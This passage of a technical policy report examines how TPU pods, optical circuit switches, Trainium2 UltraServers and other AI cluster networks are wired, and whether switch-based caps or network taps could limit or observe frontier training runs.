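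If one link in a ring slows down, the whole ring slows to the same speed. TPU v4 can route packets around a failed optical switch, but those packets then share links with other traffic, and Zu and colleagues found that this halves the speed of communication between neighbouring chips. Training steps for the language models they tested took only 1% to 3% longer, since communication takes up only part of each step.

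### The fixed pods: TPU v2 and TPU v3

Google's first two training systems had no optical circuit switches. A TPU v2 pod joined 256 chips in a 16×16 torus, and a TPU v3 pod joined 1,024 in a 32×32 torus. Google also connected four TPU v3 pods into a 128×32 mesh of 4,096 chips to study how to train large models. Scale-up networks of a thousand chips or more have therefore existed for several years without separate switches of any kind, although these pods were awkward to run.

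Failures were the biggest problem. Training normally needs every chip in the job to work at the same time. In TPU v3 one server could control eight chips, so 1,024 chips needed 128 servers. If each server is available 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, all 128 are available at once 88% of the time. If each is available 99% of the time, that falls to 28%. A broken server also takes its chips out of the grid, which breaks the rings that pass through them. *Highly Available Data Parallel ML training on Mesh Networks* (2020) explored a way to continue training after a failure: the chips send packets around a failed block of four or eight chips, and the all-reduce uses the remaining healthy chips.

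Sharing a pod was also difficult. Jouppi and colleagues explain that a job of 256 chips needed 256 idle chips next to each other. A pod could have far more than that free and still be unable to start the job if smaller jobs were scattered across the grid. Google's scheduler sometimes had to interrupt small jobs to make room for a large one. A new pod could not be used until technicians had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable, so one late delivery delayed the whole machine.

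The optical switches in TPU v4 mostly solved these problems between blocks, since they can join any free blocks into one torus. The wiring inside each 64-chip block is still fixed. *Morphlux* (Vijaya Kumar, Ding and colleagues, 2025) simulated a cluster of such blocks, filled it with small jobs and then removed a fifth of them at random. In the worst block, the largest job that would fit could use only 30% of the idle chips. Small jobs also waste bandwidth, because each chip divides its bandwidth equally among the three dimensions of the torus. A job that occupies only part of a block may be able to use only one or two dimensions, losing up to two-thirds of its bandwidth.

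Most of this matters more to a cloud company with many small customers than to a developer who wants a whole pod for one training run. The developer's serious problem is failures.

### Why copper stays close to the rack

An electrical signal weakens as it travels along a copper cable, and it weakens faster at higher data rates. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network designed at Huawei. The design uses plain copper cables for distances of about 1 metre, "active" copper cables, which contain electronics that restore the signal, for about 10 metres, and optical fibre for anything longer.

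Fibre needs a transceiver at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back. According to Jouppi and colleagues, an optical link costs more than ten times as much as an electrical one. Optical links also fail more often. *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) estimates that an optical link lasts 1 to 10 million hours on average and a copper link about 100 million. At those rates, a cluster with 10,000 optical links would have one fail every 4 to 42 days, while a cluster with 10,000 copper links would have one fail about every 14 months.

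Designers therefore use copper wherever it will reach. On a TPU v4 board, four chips form a square with four links between them, which leaves 16 links to other boards. A block of 64 chips has 64 links on its boards and 80 in copper cables. In the full pod of 4,096 chips, 9,216 of the 12,288 links are copper and the remaining quarter are optical. Jouppi says Google's chip-to-chip network is 50 times as fast as Ethernet and ten times cheaper, partly because it uses short copper connections.

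The longest links in a torus are usually those that join its opposite edges. In TPU v3, some of these links ran between racks too far apart for copper, so Google used optical cables there even though the pod had no optical switches. A company that wants to avoid optics altogether has to keep its torus within a few racks, as Amazon did with Trainium2.

### Trainium2: a torus in two racks

Patel and colleagues describe the wiring of Amazon's UltraServer, which joins four servers of 16 Trainium2 chips each. Each chip has four neighbours in its server, one on the same circuit board and three reached through a passive copper panel at the back. Each of these connections carries 128 gigabytes a second in each direction.

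Active copper cables connect the servers in rings, which form the third dimension of the torus. These connections carry only 64 gigabytes a second in each direction.

The third dimension is slower because a chip has a limited number of data lanes to divide among its connections. According to Patel and colleagues, Amazon could have made all three dimensions equally fast, but only in a 4×4×2 torus of 32 chips. They argue that 64 chips with one slower dimension are probably the better choice for large language models.

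The four servers fit in two neighbouring racks, so the longest cable is less than 2 metres. Patel and colleagues think Amazon could extend the same design to 256 chips in a row of racks before it needed optics. But a single broken chip already puts all 64 chips of an UltraServer out of action, and in the larger torus it would stop all 256.

Amazon connects its UltraServers to each other with ordinary packet switches. Each chip has 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) a second of bandwidth to this Ethernet network, about a twenty-sixth of the 640 gigabytes a second it can send to its neighbours. In December 2024 Patel and colleagues reported that Amazon was building a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. At 64 chips each, that makes 6,250 UltraServers, and any gradients they exchange have to cross packet switches. A throttle at the edge of the UltraServer would therefore work about as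 well as one at the edge of an Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs, even though the UltraServer has no packet switches inside it. Google's pods are very different because they are up to 150 times as large as an UltraServer.

### Boardfly and UB-Mesh

For the TPU 8i, a 2026 chip that mainly runs trained models, Google replaced the torus with a layout called Boardfly, in which the chips still forward the traffic without packet switches. Gupta and Mugazambi describe a pod of 36 groups linked by optical circuit switches, where each group has 32 chips on eight boards of four. Every group has a direct optical link to every other group, so a packet needs at most seven hops: up to three to reach the right exit from its own group, one to the destination group, and up to three more to the destination chip.

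These short routes limit Boardfly's size. Krause calculates that each group has 40 optical ports and uses 35 of them to reach the other groups in its pod. With all 40 in use, the design could link 41 groups, or 1,312 chips. A larger network would need another layer and longer routes. Google kept the torus for the TPU 8t, its chip for large training runs.

Huawei's UB-Mesh links chips directly but still uses packet switching. Its basic unit is a rack with eight boards of eight AI chips, which Huawei calls NPUs. Each chip has 14 direct links, seven to the other chips on its board and seven to the chips in the same position on the other boards, so it can reach any chip in the rack in at most two hops. As in a TPU, a router in each chip forwards packets for other chips. The sender can also write a route into the packet, as a list of up to six instructions for the routers along the way. This lets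 the chips use longer paths that would otherwise be idle.

Liao and colleagues based the design on the traffic they measured for their own 2-trillion-parameter model. About 97% of the data came from splitting individual layers or long texts across chips, and engineers can usually keep that traffic among nearby chips. The exchange of gradients between copies of the model made up only 1.3%, but it usually had to travel furthest. In their simulations of a cluster of about 8,000 chips, racks with direct links trained models at 93% to 96% of the speed of racks in which every connection went through a large switch.

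Chips connect directly to each other only within a rack. Small packet switches in each rack collect the traffic for other racks, and cables between these switches join 16 racks into a group of 1,024 chips. Large packet switches connect up to about 8,000 chips, and a conventional network of switches extends the cluster to 100,000 or more. Liao and colleagues calculate that the design needs 98% fewer large switches than a fully switched network, but this figure excludes the small switches, and each rack has 72 of them, more than its number of chips in regular use.

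How much of UB-Mesh a switch-based limit covers would therefore depend on how the limit defines a switch. If the definition includes the small switches, the largest ungoverned group is a rack of 64 chips, the same size as a Trainium2 UltraServer. If it includes only large switches, 1,024 chips could train together without sending any data through governed equipment.

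## Optical circuit switches and what they can see

A rule could also define "switch" broadly enough to include the optical circuit switches in Google's pods. How much this would achieve depends on what such a device can measure and control. The best-documented example is Palomar. Google designed it after several years of using another company's optical switches, which it found hard to keep reliable in large numbers. Urata and colleagues report that Google had built and installed tens of thousands of Palomars by 2022.

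### How Palomar steers light

Palomar has 136 ports on each side and can join any port on one side to any port on the other. Between the fibres, the light crosses open space:

1. Light leaves the incoming fibre through a tiny lens, which shapes it into a narrow beam.
2. The beam hits a mirror in the first of two arrays. The tilt of this mirror decides which mirror in the second array the beam reaches.
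3. The second mirror turns the beam towards the outgoing fibre.
4. Another lens focuses the beam into that fibre.

Two mirrors that each tilt about two axes can aim the beam at the right fibre and also control the angle at which it arrives. A single mirror could only aim the beam, and a fibre accepts little light from the wrong angle.

Google calibrates every switch before use and stores the best mirror voltages for all 136 × 136 = 18,496 pairs of ports. When software requests a new path, the switch looks up the voltages for that pair and applies them, which tilts the two mirrors and leaves the other paths unchanged. A control loop then makes small corrections until as much light as possible gets through.

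The mirrors cannot hold their positions without voltage, so Google gives the switches backup power.

Turning the mirrors takes milliseconds, but the equipment at both ends of the fibre then has to restart the link. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* puts the whole change in the range of seconds. Lockwood's online notes on TPU systems give ten seconds for rewiring a TPU v4 torus.

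Each fibre carries light in both directions at once. A small device called a circulator at each end separates outgoing from incoming light. This halves the number of fibres and ports. Without circulators, a TPU v4 pod would need 96 optical switches instead of 48, according to *Lightwave Fabrics* (Liu, Urata and colleagues, 2023).

### What the switch can measure

Palomar contains two cameras, one for each array of mirrors. Their images show where each mirror is pointing, and the control loop uses them to correct the mirrors' positions. Google shines a separate monitoring beam onto the mirrors at a wavelength of 850 nanometres, while the data travels at about 1,300. Optical filters send only the monitoring beam to the cameras, so the cameras do not record the data.

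Some other optical switches have a light detector for every mirror. Palomar uses cameras instead, which lowered its cost. Neither Urata and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues describe any sensor in Palomar that measures the strength of the data signal. A later switch may have one, since Liu and colleagues were working on a larger switch with better monitoring of link quality.

Even a switch that measured signal strength would reveal little about the cluster's workload. High-speed links usually keep transmitting filler when they have no data to send, so a busy link and an idle one can look equally bright. Signal strength can help find faults, since a weak signal can indicate a dirty connector or a failing laser, and no signal can indicate an unplugged cable.

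Palomar's own software therefore tracks only which port connects to which, the positions of the mirrors, the brightness of the monitoring beam and the health of the switch's parts. It has no access to packet addresses, the contents of the data or the amount of data that passes through. It also cannot distinguish training from inference, because both can run over the same connections.

### The wiring of a TPU v4 pod

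Zu and colleagues explain how Google uses these switches in its TPU v4 pods. Each 64-chip block, which they call a cube, has 96 optical links, 16 on each of its six faces. The pod's 64 cubes have 6,144 links, all leading to the 48 optical switches. Each cross-connect joins two links into one connection between chips, so a fully connected pod has 3,072 optical connections.

Each switch serves one dimension of the torus and one of the 16 positions on a face. For example, the switch for position 5 in the x dimension receives link 5 from the left and right faces of every cube. The 64 cubes have 128 such links, which leaves eight of Palomar's 136 ports free for tests and repairs. Three dimensions with 16 positions each require 48 switches.

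This wiring lets software make any two cubes in the building neighbours, but it can't join any two chips. For example, a chip at position 5 on the right face of one cube can connect only to the chip at position 5 on the left face of a cube. The copper cables inside each cube are fixed.

### A job from request to start

Suppose a user asks for 512 chips in an 8×8×8 torus. This shape made up 9.6% of the groups of chips that users requested on one day in November 2022, in a sample by Jouppi and colleagues. The job needs eight cubes, and several programs share the work of setting it up:

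1. The user sends the request to Borg, the program that schedules work in Google's data centres. When the job's turn comes, Borg picks eight free cubes and publishes the list along with the shape.
2. The Pod Manager, which controls the optical switches, regularly checks Borg for new requests. It gives each cube a place in a 2×2×2 arrangement and works out which cubes have to be neighbours.
3. The Pod Manager compares the cross-connects it needs with the existing ones and sends commands to the switches for those that differ. The switches turn their mirrors.
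4. If every switch succeeds, the Pod Manager confirms this to Borg. If a port is faulty, it rejects the cubes and Borg proposes others.
5. Borg sends the job to the 128 servers that control the chips. Each server first checks its hardware and runs a small test workload.
6. The libtpunet library checks the torus, fills in the forwarding tables and opens the links.
7. XLA compiles the user's program for this shape, the servers load it onto the chips, and training starts.

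The wiring then stays fixed until the job ends or fails, although Jouppi and colleagues note that the switches would allow changes during a job. If a server breaks, Borg signals the job to save its progress, where possible, and later restarts it on healthy cubes.

The number of cross-connects follows from the shape. Take two cubes, A and B, that are neighbours in the x dimension. To close every row of chips into a ring, the right face of A has to connect to the left face of B, and the right face of B to the left face of A. Each of the 16 x switches handles one position on these faces, so it makes two cross-connects for this pair of cubes. The eight cubes form four such pairs, which makes eight cross-connects in each x switch. The same is true of the y and z switches, so the total is

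48 switches × 8 cross-connects = 384

A 512-chip torus has 3 × 512 = 1,536 links. The other 1,152 are copper connections inside the cubes.

The same eight cubes could also form a long 4×4×32 torus, which suits some kinds of pipeline parallelism. This shape needs 384 cross-connects too, but at least 320 of them would have to change. In the x and y dimensions, each cube's right face connects to its own left face, so all 256 cross-connects in those switches change. In the z dimension, four rings of two cubes become one ring of eight, and half of the 128 cross-connects can stay if the Pod Manager orders the cubes suitably.

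Software can also shift the connections that close the rings so that they lead to a different cube. This arrangement, called a twisted torus, shortens the longest routes. In the sample by Jouppi and colleagues, 28% of the groups used one.

Zu and colleagues report many tens of thousands of cross-connect changes per pod every day, because so many jobs start and stop. The job in the example takes 384 changes, so 100 jobs like it would account for 38,400.

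### Who has which information

The cross-connects show which cubes can exchange data inside the pod, and in what arrangement. The 16 switches for one dimension all join the cubes in the same way, so the settings of three switches, one per dimension, would be enough to reconstruct the shape of every job that uses whole cubes. An inspector could use those settings to count the chips that can work together in the pod.

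The switch itself has only port numbers. Google keeps a separate database of which fibre leads to which cube, and the Pod Manager relies on it. Without a trustworthy copy of that database, someone reading the switch settings can tell which ports are connected but not what equipment is attached to them.

The switches are also not used to arrange small jobs. In the sample by Jouppi and colleagues, 29% of the groups were smaller than one cube and used only the copper connections inside it. Several such jobs can share a cube without any change to the optical switches.

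| Information about a TPU v4 job | Where it is available |
|---|---|
| Which ports connect to each other | Optical switches, Pod Manager |
| Which cube is at the end of each fibre | Google's database, Pod Manager |
| Which chips belong to the job | Borg, libtpunet |
| The quality of each link | Chips, healthd |
| Where each packet is going | On-chip routers |
| What the data contains | The chips that send and receive it |

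A regulator who controlled only the optical switches could still separate one group of cubes from another, as Google already does for its cloud customers. Jouppi and colleagues describe this separation as an air gap, since no light can pass between the groups. But the gap exists only in the fast network between the chips. Every server also connects to the ordinary data centre network, which Google manages separately, and two groups of cubes could exchange data more slowly over that network. A limit that used the optical switches to separate groups would therefore still need a throttle or monitor on the servers' other connections.

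### Why Google chose optical switches

Google wanted TPU v4 pods to have four times as many chips as TPU v3 pods. Many of the links at that size had to be optical anyway, and adding switches to them cost relatively little. Jouppi and colleagues put all the optical equipment, including the fibre and the transceivers, at less than 5% of the pod's cost and less than 3% of its power. A Palomar switch uses at most 108 watts, so the 48 in a pod use at most about 5.2 kilowatts, or 1.3 watts per TPU.

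Liu and colleagues compared three ways to connect the 64 cubes of a pod, based on Google's internal estimates:

| Connection between cubes | Cost of the pod | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed optical cables | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optical circuit switches | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| Packet switches of Google's data centre network | 1.24 | 1.10 |

A pod with packet switches would cost about 17% more than one with optical switches. Google's reasons for leaving packet switches out were thus commercial, and another company could do the same without trying to evade any rule.

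Fixed cables would have been slightly cheaper still, but optical switches make it much easier to work around failures. Liu and colleagues calculate that if each server were available 99.9% of the time, a pod with optical switches could reliably provide three groups of 1,024 chips, each using a quarter of the pod, while a pod with fixed wiring could provide only one. Optical switches allow more groups because software can replace a cube that contains a broken server with any healthy cube.

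The switches can fail too, and each of them serves all 64 cubes. If each switch is available 99.9% of the time, then all 48 are available at once

0.999⁴⁸ ≈ 95%

of the time. With 96 switches, the figure would fall to about 91%, which is another reason why the circulators matter.

In practice, Palomar has done better than this example. Liu and colleagues report that a single switch is typically available more than 99.98% of the time. Even at exactly 99.98%, a pod would have at least one switch out of service for about 3.5 days a year. Google avoids losing those days by routing packets around the failed switch. Zu and colleagues report that this raised the availability of the system to 99.98%, compared with about 94% for jobs of around 3,200 chips without rerouting. The two 99.98% figures match by coincidence, since the first is for a single switch and the second is for a whole pod.

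Zu and colleagues also report that 0.08% of servers and 0.04% of optical switches fail each day. A pod has 1,024 servers, so about four fail every five days. The pod has only 48 optical switches, so one fails about every 52 days.

### Optical switches in newer TPUs

Google still uses optical switches to join cubes into pods and to divide pods among jobs. In Ironwood, the previous TPU generation, they connect 4×4×4 cubes into a pod of 9,216 chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* reports that Google announced the current generation's two chips in April 2026. In the TPU 8t, the training chip, the optical switches also route around failures automatically. Google aims for this chip to spend 97% of its time on productive work, according to NAND Research. In the TPU 8i, the optical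 switches connect the groups of the Boardfly network.

These pods are too large for Palomar if Google wires them the same way as TPU v4. Each cube needs two ports on every switch, so Ironwood's 9,216 chips, which make 144 cubes, would need 288 ports. The TPU 8t's 9,600 chips would make 150 cubes and need 300. The larger switch that Liu and colleagues were developing in 2023 has 300 ports on each side. This match suggests that Google's newer pods use that switch or a similar one, and that the number of ports still limits pod size. Liu and colleagues also list the size of the cube and of the chips' forwarding tables as constraints.

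Google also uses Palomar outside its pods. In its general data centre network, optical switches replaced the top layer of packet switches, which cut the network's cost by 30% and its power use by 41%. But each optical path in this network starts and ends at a block of packet switches, so a throttle or monitor in those blocks would still work.

### Smaller and faster optical switches

Optical switches differ widely in size and speed. Urata and colleagues list a robotic model with 1,008 ports on each side that takes minutes to make each connection because it moves the plugs. At the other extreme, *SHORTCUT* (Hammer, Juerss and Schmid, 2025) lists a prototype that switches in 100 nanoseconds but has only eight ports.

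A link carries no data while its path changes. The last column of this table shows how much data a TPU v4 link could have sent in that time, at 50 gigabytes a second in each direction.

| Switch | Ports | Switching time | Data not sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic | 1,008 | Minutes | 3 terabytes a minute |
| Tilting mirrors | 320 | 15 milliseconds | 750 megabytes |
| Small switches in ACOS | 2 to 4 outputs | Under 10 milliseconds | Up to 500 megabytes |
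| InfinitePOD transceiver | 3 paths | Under 1 millisecond | Up to 50 megabytes |
| Rotor switch | 128 | 7 microseconds | 350 kilobytes |
| Silicon photonic prototype | 32 | 7 microseconds | 350 kilobytes |
| Wavelength-routed prototype | 8 | 100 nanoseconds | 5 kilobytes |

Faster switches generally have fewer ports. The rotor switch is fast and has many ports, but it steps through a fixed set of connection patterns instead of making any connection on request.

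Two recent designs do without a large central switch. *InfinitePOD* (Shou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also known as InfiniteHBD, puts a small optical switch inside every transceiver. Each transceiver can send its light along one of two fibres to other servers or loop it back to a GPU in the same server. To choose a path, it splits the light into two branches and heats one branch slightly. This shifts the light waves in that branch, so the light leaves by a different exit when the branches rejoin.

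One fibre leads to the next server in a row and the other to the server after that. If a server fails, its neighbours switch to the second fibre and skip it. The transceivers at both ends of the row loop the light back, closing the row into a ring. Software can therefore make rings of almost any length, and in principle one could run through a whole data centre.

Shou and colleagues intend these rings for tensor parallelism. Data parallelism would stay on an ordinary network with packet switches. A throttle on that network would still slow training, unless a developer also sent the gradients over the rings, which would suit a ring all-reduce.

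The design is at an early stage. The test board that Shou and colleagues built did not yet include the switching part of the chip. They also connected 32 GPUs in a ring, but with ordinary transceivers and cables that they rearranged by hand.

Amir, Krebs and colleagues (2026), in *ACOS*, go further and use optical switches for all traffic between GPUs, with no packet switches. Their design uses many cheap, commercially available switches with only a few ports each. The builder installs several fixed networks side by side, such as a ring for tensor parallelism, a line for pipeline parallelism and a torus for data parallelism. A small switch on each fibre leaving a GPU selects one of these networks. Other small switches divide a ring into shorter ones, join two rings or skip a broken GPU. A cluster of 16 GPUs would need 76 switches, costing about $125 per GPU.

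During training, the GPUs might change networks tens or hundreds of times a second. A central controller could not keep up with thousands of switches at that rate, so each server sets its own switches. Before a GPU sends anything on a new network, it waits until light arrives from its neighbour, which shows that the neighbour has changed networks too. Amir and colleagues designed versions for up to 32,000 GPUs but tested their performance only in simulation.

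ACOS would be harder to inspect than a TPU v4 pod. In Google's design, 48 switches and one Pod Manager hold the complete map of connections between cubes, and the map usually stays the same during a job. In ACOS, a slow central controller sets the switches that divide rings and bypass failures, but no single device records which network each GPU is using at a given moment. The design also removes the boundary between the scale-up and scale-out networks, where several proposals would place a throttle.

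Even faster switches could change the wiring in the middle of a single all-reduce, which Hammer and colleagues simulate with delays as short as 10 microseconds. But faster switching does not reveal more about the data. In a wavelength-routed switch, the sender chooses the destination by changing the colour of its laser, and a passive optical part directs each colour to a different port. That part has no settings to read, so it would give an inspector even less information than Palomar.

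## How much training fits inside one pod, and which limits it escapes

A developer can train a model inside one of Google's pods without sending gradients through a packet switch, so a cap or monitor in those switches can't limit or observe that traffic. How much this matters depends on how large a training run one pod can finish. A pod of Google's newest training chips would take about seven weeks to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which California's frontier AI law starts to apply, while Amazon's 64-chip UltraServer would take almost two centuries.

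### The largest pods

This table lists the largest groups that Google and Amazon have joined without packet switches since 2021. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second. The last column shows how many operations each group could do in 90 days at 40% of its peak speed.

| Year | System | Chips | Number format | Peak speed (exaflops) | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | TPU v4 | 4,096 | 16-bit | 1.1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
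| 2023 | TPU v5p | 8,960 | 16-bit | 4.1 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | Trainium2 | 64 | 16-bit | 0.043 | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 2025 | Ironwood | 9,216 | 8-bit | 42.5 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | TPU 8t | 9,600 | 8-bit | about 60 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | TPU 8t | 9,600 | 4-bit | 121 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |

Google's own pages confirm the TPU figures. Google Cloud lists 4,096 chips for a TPU v4 pod, and its pages *TPU v5p* and *TPU7x (Ironwood)* give the next two sizes. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google's announcement of the TPU 8t, gives that chip's figures of 9,600 chips and 121 exaflops. AWS describes the same 64-chip Trainium2 torus as Patel and colleagues, who put each chip's peak at 667 trillion operations a second.

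The number of chips in a pod has hardly grown since 2023. The TPU 8t pod has only 7% more chips than the TPU v5p pod, and nearly all of its extra speed comes from faster chips and lower-precision arithmetic. Vahdat's advertised gain of almost three times the computing power of an Ironwood pod compares 4-bit arithmetic on the new chip with 8-bit arithmetic on the old one. At 8 bits the gain is probably about 40%.

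A single job also can't always use a whole pod. On TPU v5p, a job can use at most 6,144 chips, about two-thirds of the pod. Google Cloud describes no such limit for Ironwood, and *From silicon to softmax* (Gupta and Krishnan, 2025) presents a full pod of 9,216 chips as a single machine for training large models. As of mid-November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed the TPU 8t as "coming soon", so Ironwood's pod was the largest customers could rent.

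### Ninety days on one pod

The number of operations a pod can do is

chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that goes into useful work on the model. For a TPU 8t pod at 4-bit precision, with 40% utilisation and 90 days (7.8 million seconds), this gives

9,600 × 12.6 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁶

Google has not published an 8-bit peak for this chip. Gupta and Mugazambi write that 4-bit numbers double the speed of its matrix unit, which implies that the 8-bit peak is about half the 4-bit peak. At that rate, the pod would perform 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations.

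The same calculation for Trainium2 is

64 × 667 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10²³

A TPU 8t pod at 8 bits is about 1,400 times as fast as a Trainium2 UltraServer. The pod has 150 times as many chips, and each chip is about nine times as fast. Even if 8-bit arithmetic doubled Trainium2's speed, the pod would still be hundreds of times as fast as an UltraServer.

Lucid Computing assumes 40% utilization because Meta reported 38% to 43% when training Llama 3.1 405B. But Meta trained that model mostly with 16-bit numbers. Shorter numbers make it harder to keep a chip busy, because they speed up the arithmetic but not the memory or the network.

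ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) notes that some steps of training need more precise numbers, so the 4-bit result is best read as an upper limit. If half the operations ran at 4 bits and half at 8 bits, the pod would do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

Failures reduce the total further. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 models spent 93% of their training time making progress and lost the rest to faults and restarts. Google is aiming for 97% on the TPU 8t.

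A developer would also have to leave some chips idle as spares. An Ironwood pod has 2,304 servers. If each one works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, all of them work at once only

0.999²³⁰⁴ ≈ 10%

of the time. In practice, according to the same 2026 paper, a popular job size is 2,048 chips, and an Ironwood pod can run four such jobs while keeping 16 of its 144 blocks in reserve. One job of 8,192 chips would leave the same reserve. In 90 days it could do about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations on Ironwood, or 1.6 × 10²⁶ on the TPU 8t, both at 8 bits. None of these corrections moves the result by as much as the choice between 4-bit and 8-bit numbers does.

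### Legal thresholds and frontier runs

Laws on advanced AI often use the number of training operations to define which models they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The number of operations in a training run depends on the model and the amount of training text. In Lucid's example of a frontier run, a model that needs 24 trillion operations per token trains on 40 trillion tokens, for a total of about 10²⁷ operations. Number formats with fewer bits let the same chips finish the run faster, but they don't reduce this total.

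The next table shows how long one pod would take for runs of different sizes, again at 40% utilisation.

| Run | Operations | TPU 8t, 4-bit | TPU 8t, 8-bit | Ironwood, 8-bit | Trainium2, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 2 days | 5 days | 7 days | 19 years |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 15 days | 31 days | 44 days | 119 years |
| California threshold | 10²⁶ | 24 days | 48 days | 68 days | 186 years |
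| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 120 days | 239 days | 340 days | 930 years |
| Lucid's frontier run | 10²⁷ | 239 days | 478 days | 680 days | 1,860 years |

The figures for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks developers' use of computing power. It rates its GPT-4.5 estimate as low-precision. Grok 4 is the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, but developers have since released stronger models without saying how much computing power they used to train them. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found no reliable estimates for recent models. It quotes a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos with around 10²⁷ operations, which would fit Epoch AI's long-term trend.

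One pod can therefore train a model that the law treats as frontier, but it probably couldn't train one as large as the leading developers' current models in the usual few months. Epoch AI counts Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model above the legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations and projects about 30 by the start of 2027.

The gap between a pod and the largest runs is likely to widen. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A pod's peak speed grew 3,600-fold between 2017 and 2025, or about 2.8-fold a year, according to Jouppi and colleagues' 2026 paper. Part of that growth came from switching to 8-bit numbers. If both trends continue, the share of a frontier run that fits in one pod will fall by almost half every year.

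A developer could make up some of the difference by training for longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Doubling the run to 180 days would let a TPU 8t pod do 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations at 8 bits. But the pod would need about 16 months to reach 10²⁷ operations, and by then the developer's model would be well behind its competitors'.

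### Cankaya's claim

Cankaya wrote in April 2026 that an entire frontier training run could finish inside a TPU pod without crossing a network tap (a device that copies or fingerprints traffic) on the scale-out network. The calculation above supports this for some sizes of run:

- Up to about 10²⁶ operations, the claim holds comfortably. An Ironwood pod needs 68 days at full size, or 77 days with a ninth of its chips in reserve.
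- Between 10²⁶ and about 4 × 10²⁶, it holds for a developer with a TPU 8t pod who either does much of the training at 4 bits or accepts a run of up to about six months.
- At 10²⁷, a single pod is too slow for a developer who wants to keep up with competitors. It might still suit a government that cares more about secrecy than about speed.

For Trainium2 the claim fails at every size in the table.

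A training run also has to fit in memory. The 60-trillion-parameter model that Lucid aims to prevent needs 480 terabytes during training, at 8 bytes per parameter. A rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs has only 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, but a TPU 8t pod has about 2,000 terabytes, enough to hold the model four times over. The more conventional training method takes 16 bytes per parameter, and the pod could still hold the model twice. So memory would not force the developer to spread the model over several pods.

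Google's largest training runs already use more than one pod. It trained Gemini 2.5 on several TPU v5p pods at once, in more than one data centre, using data parallelism. A tap between those pods could have recorded plenty of gradients. Cankaya's claim is about what a developer could do to keep a run inside a pod, and Google has had no reason to limit itself that way.

Even a training run inside one pod exchanges some data with the outside. The servers read training text from storage and regularly save copies of the model so that the run can resume after a failure. At about four bytes a token, the text for Lucid's example comes to 160 terabytes. Spread over 478 days, that is 4 megabytes a second, less than a ten-thousandth of what a single TPU 8t can send over the scale-out network. Each saved copy can be larger, up to 480 terabytes.

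A tap on Google's Virgo network alone would record nothing from a training run inside one TPU 8t pod. Virgo carries only traffic between chips in different pods, and the pods reach storage through Jupiter, Google's general data centre network (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026, *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*). Earlier TPUs used the general network for both kinds of traffic, as ServeTheHome reports, so a tap there would at least have recorded the training data and the saved copies. Cankaya concludes that without taps inside the pod, an inspector would have to rely on the storage network and the connections that leave the building.

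### Where packet switches return

A developer who needs more than one pod has to use packet switches. Virgo joins up to 134,000 TPU 8t chips, which is 14 pods. Together they could do about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days at 8 bits, more than twice Lucid's frontier run. Vahdat advertises clusters of up to a million chips, or about 100 pods. Siman-Tov and Singh explain that the largest runs use Jupiter to span several sites.

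The connection between pods is fast, though slower than the one inside. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* lists 19.2 terabits a second per chip inside the pod and 400 gigabits for the scale-out network. If Google counts both directions in the first number, as it does for Ironwood, the network inside the pod is 24 times as fast, compared with 48 times for Ironwood. That would mean Google has made the packet-switched part of its network relatively faster, which makes training across pods easier but also means a cap on that part could cut more bandwidth.

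Virgo has several independent sets of switches, called planes, so a fault in one does not stop the others. A regulator would have to put a cap or a monitor in every plane, because traffic could otherwise go through a plane that had neither.

Trainium2 needs packet switches at a much smaller scale. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 48,000 chips in 750 UltraServers, and the UltraServers can exchange gradients only over Amazon's Ethernet network. Anthropic's cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips could do about 8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Patel and colleagues expected even the ordinary, uncapped network to be a problem at that size, and thought Anthropic would need big advances in training methods that do not make all chips wait for each other.

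### Four limits and three kinds of network

Proposed switch-based limits would apply at one of four places: the switches of the scale-up network, the switches of the scale-out network, the edge of the capped group, or the switch chip itself, which would act as a monitor. Each limit works only if, as set out earlier, fast traffic crosses governed equipment, that equipment can measure or block the traffic, operators have no ungoverned substitutes, and the capped group is too small for a large run.

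| Limit | Fixed torus (Trainium2) | Optically switched torus (one TPU pod) | Mixed network (TPU pods joined by Virgo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap in scale-up switches | Fails: no switches | Fails: optical switches cannot measure or slow traffic | Fails inside each pod |
| Cap in scale-out switches | Works: 64 chips are too few | Fails: the pod is too large | Works for runs that need several pods |
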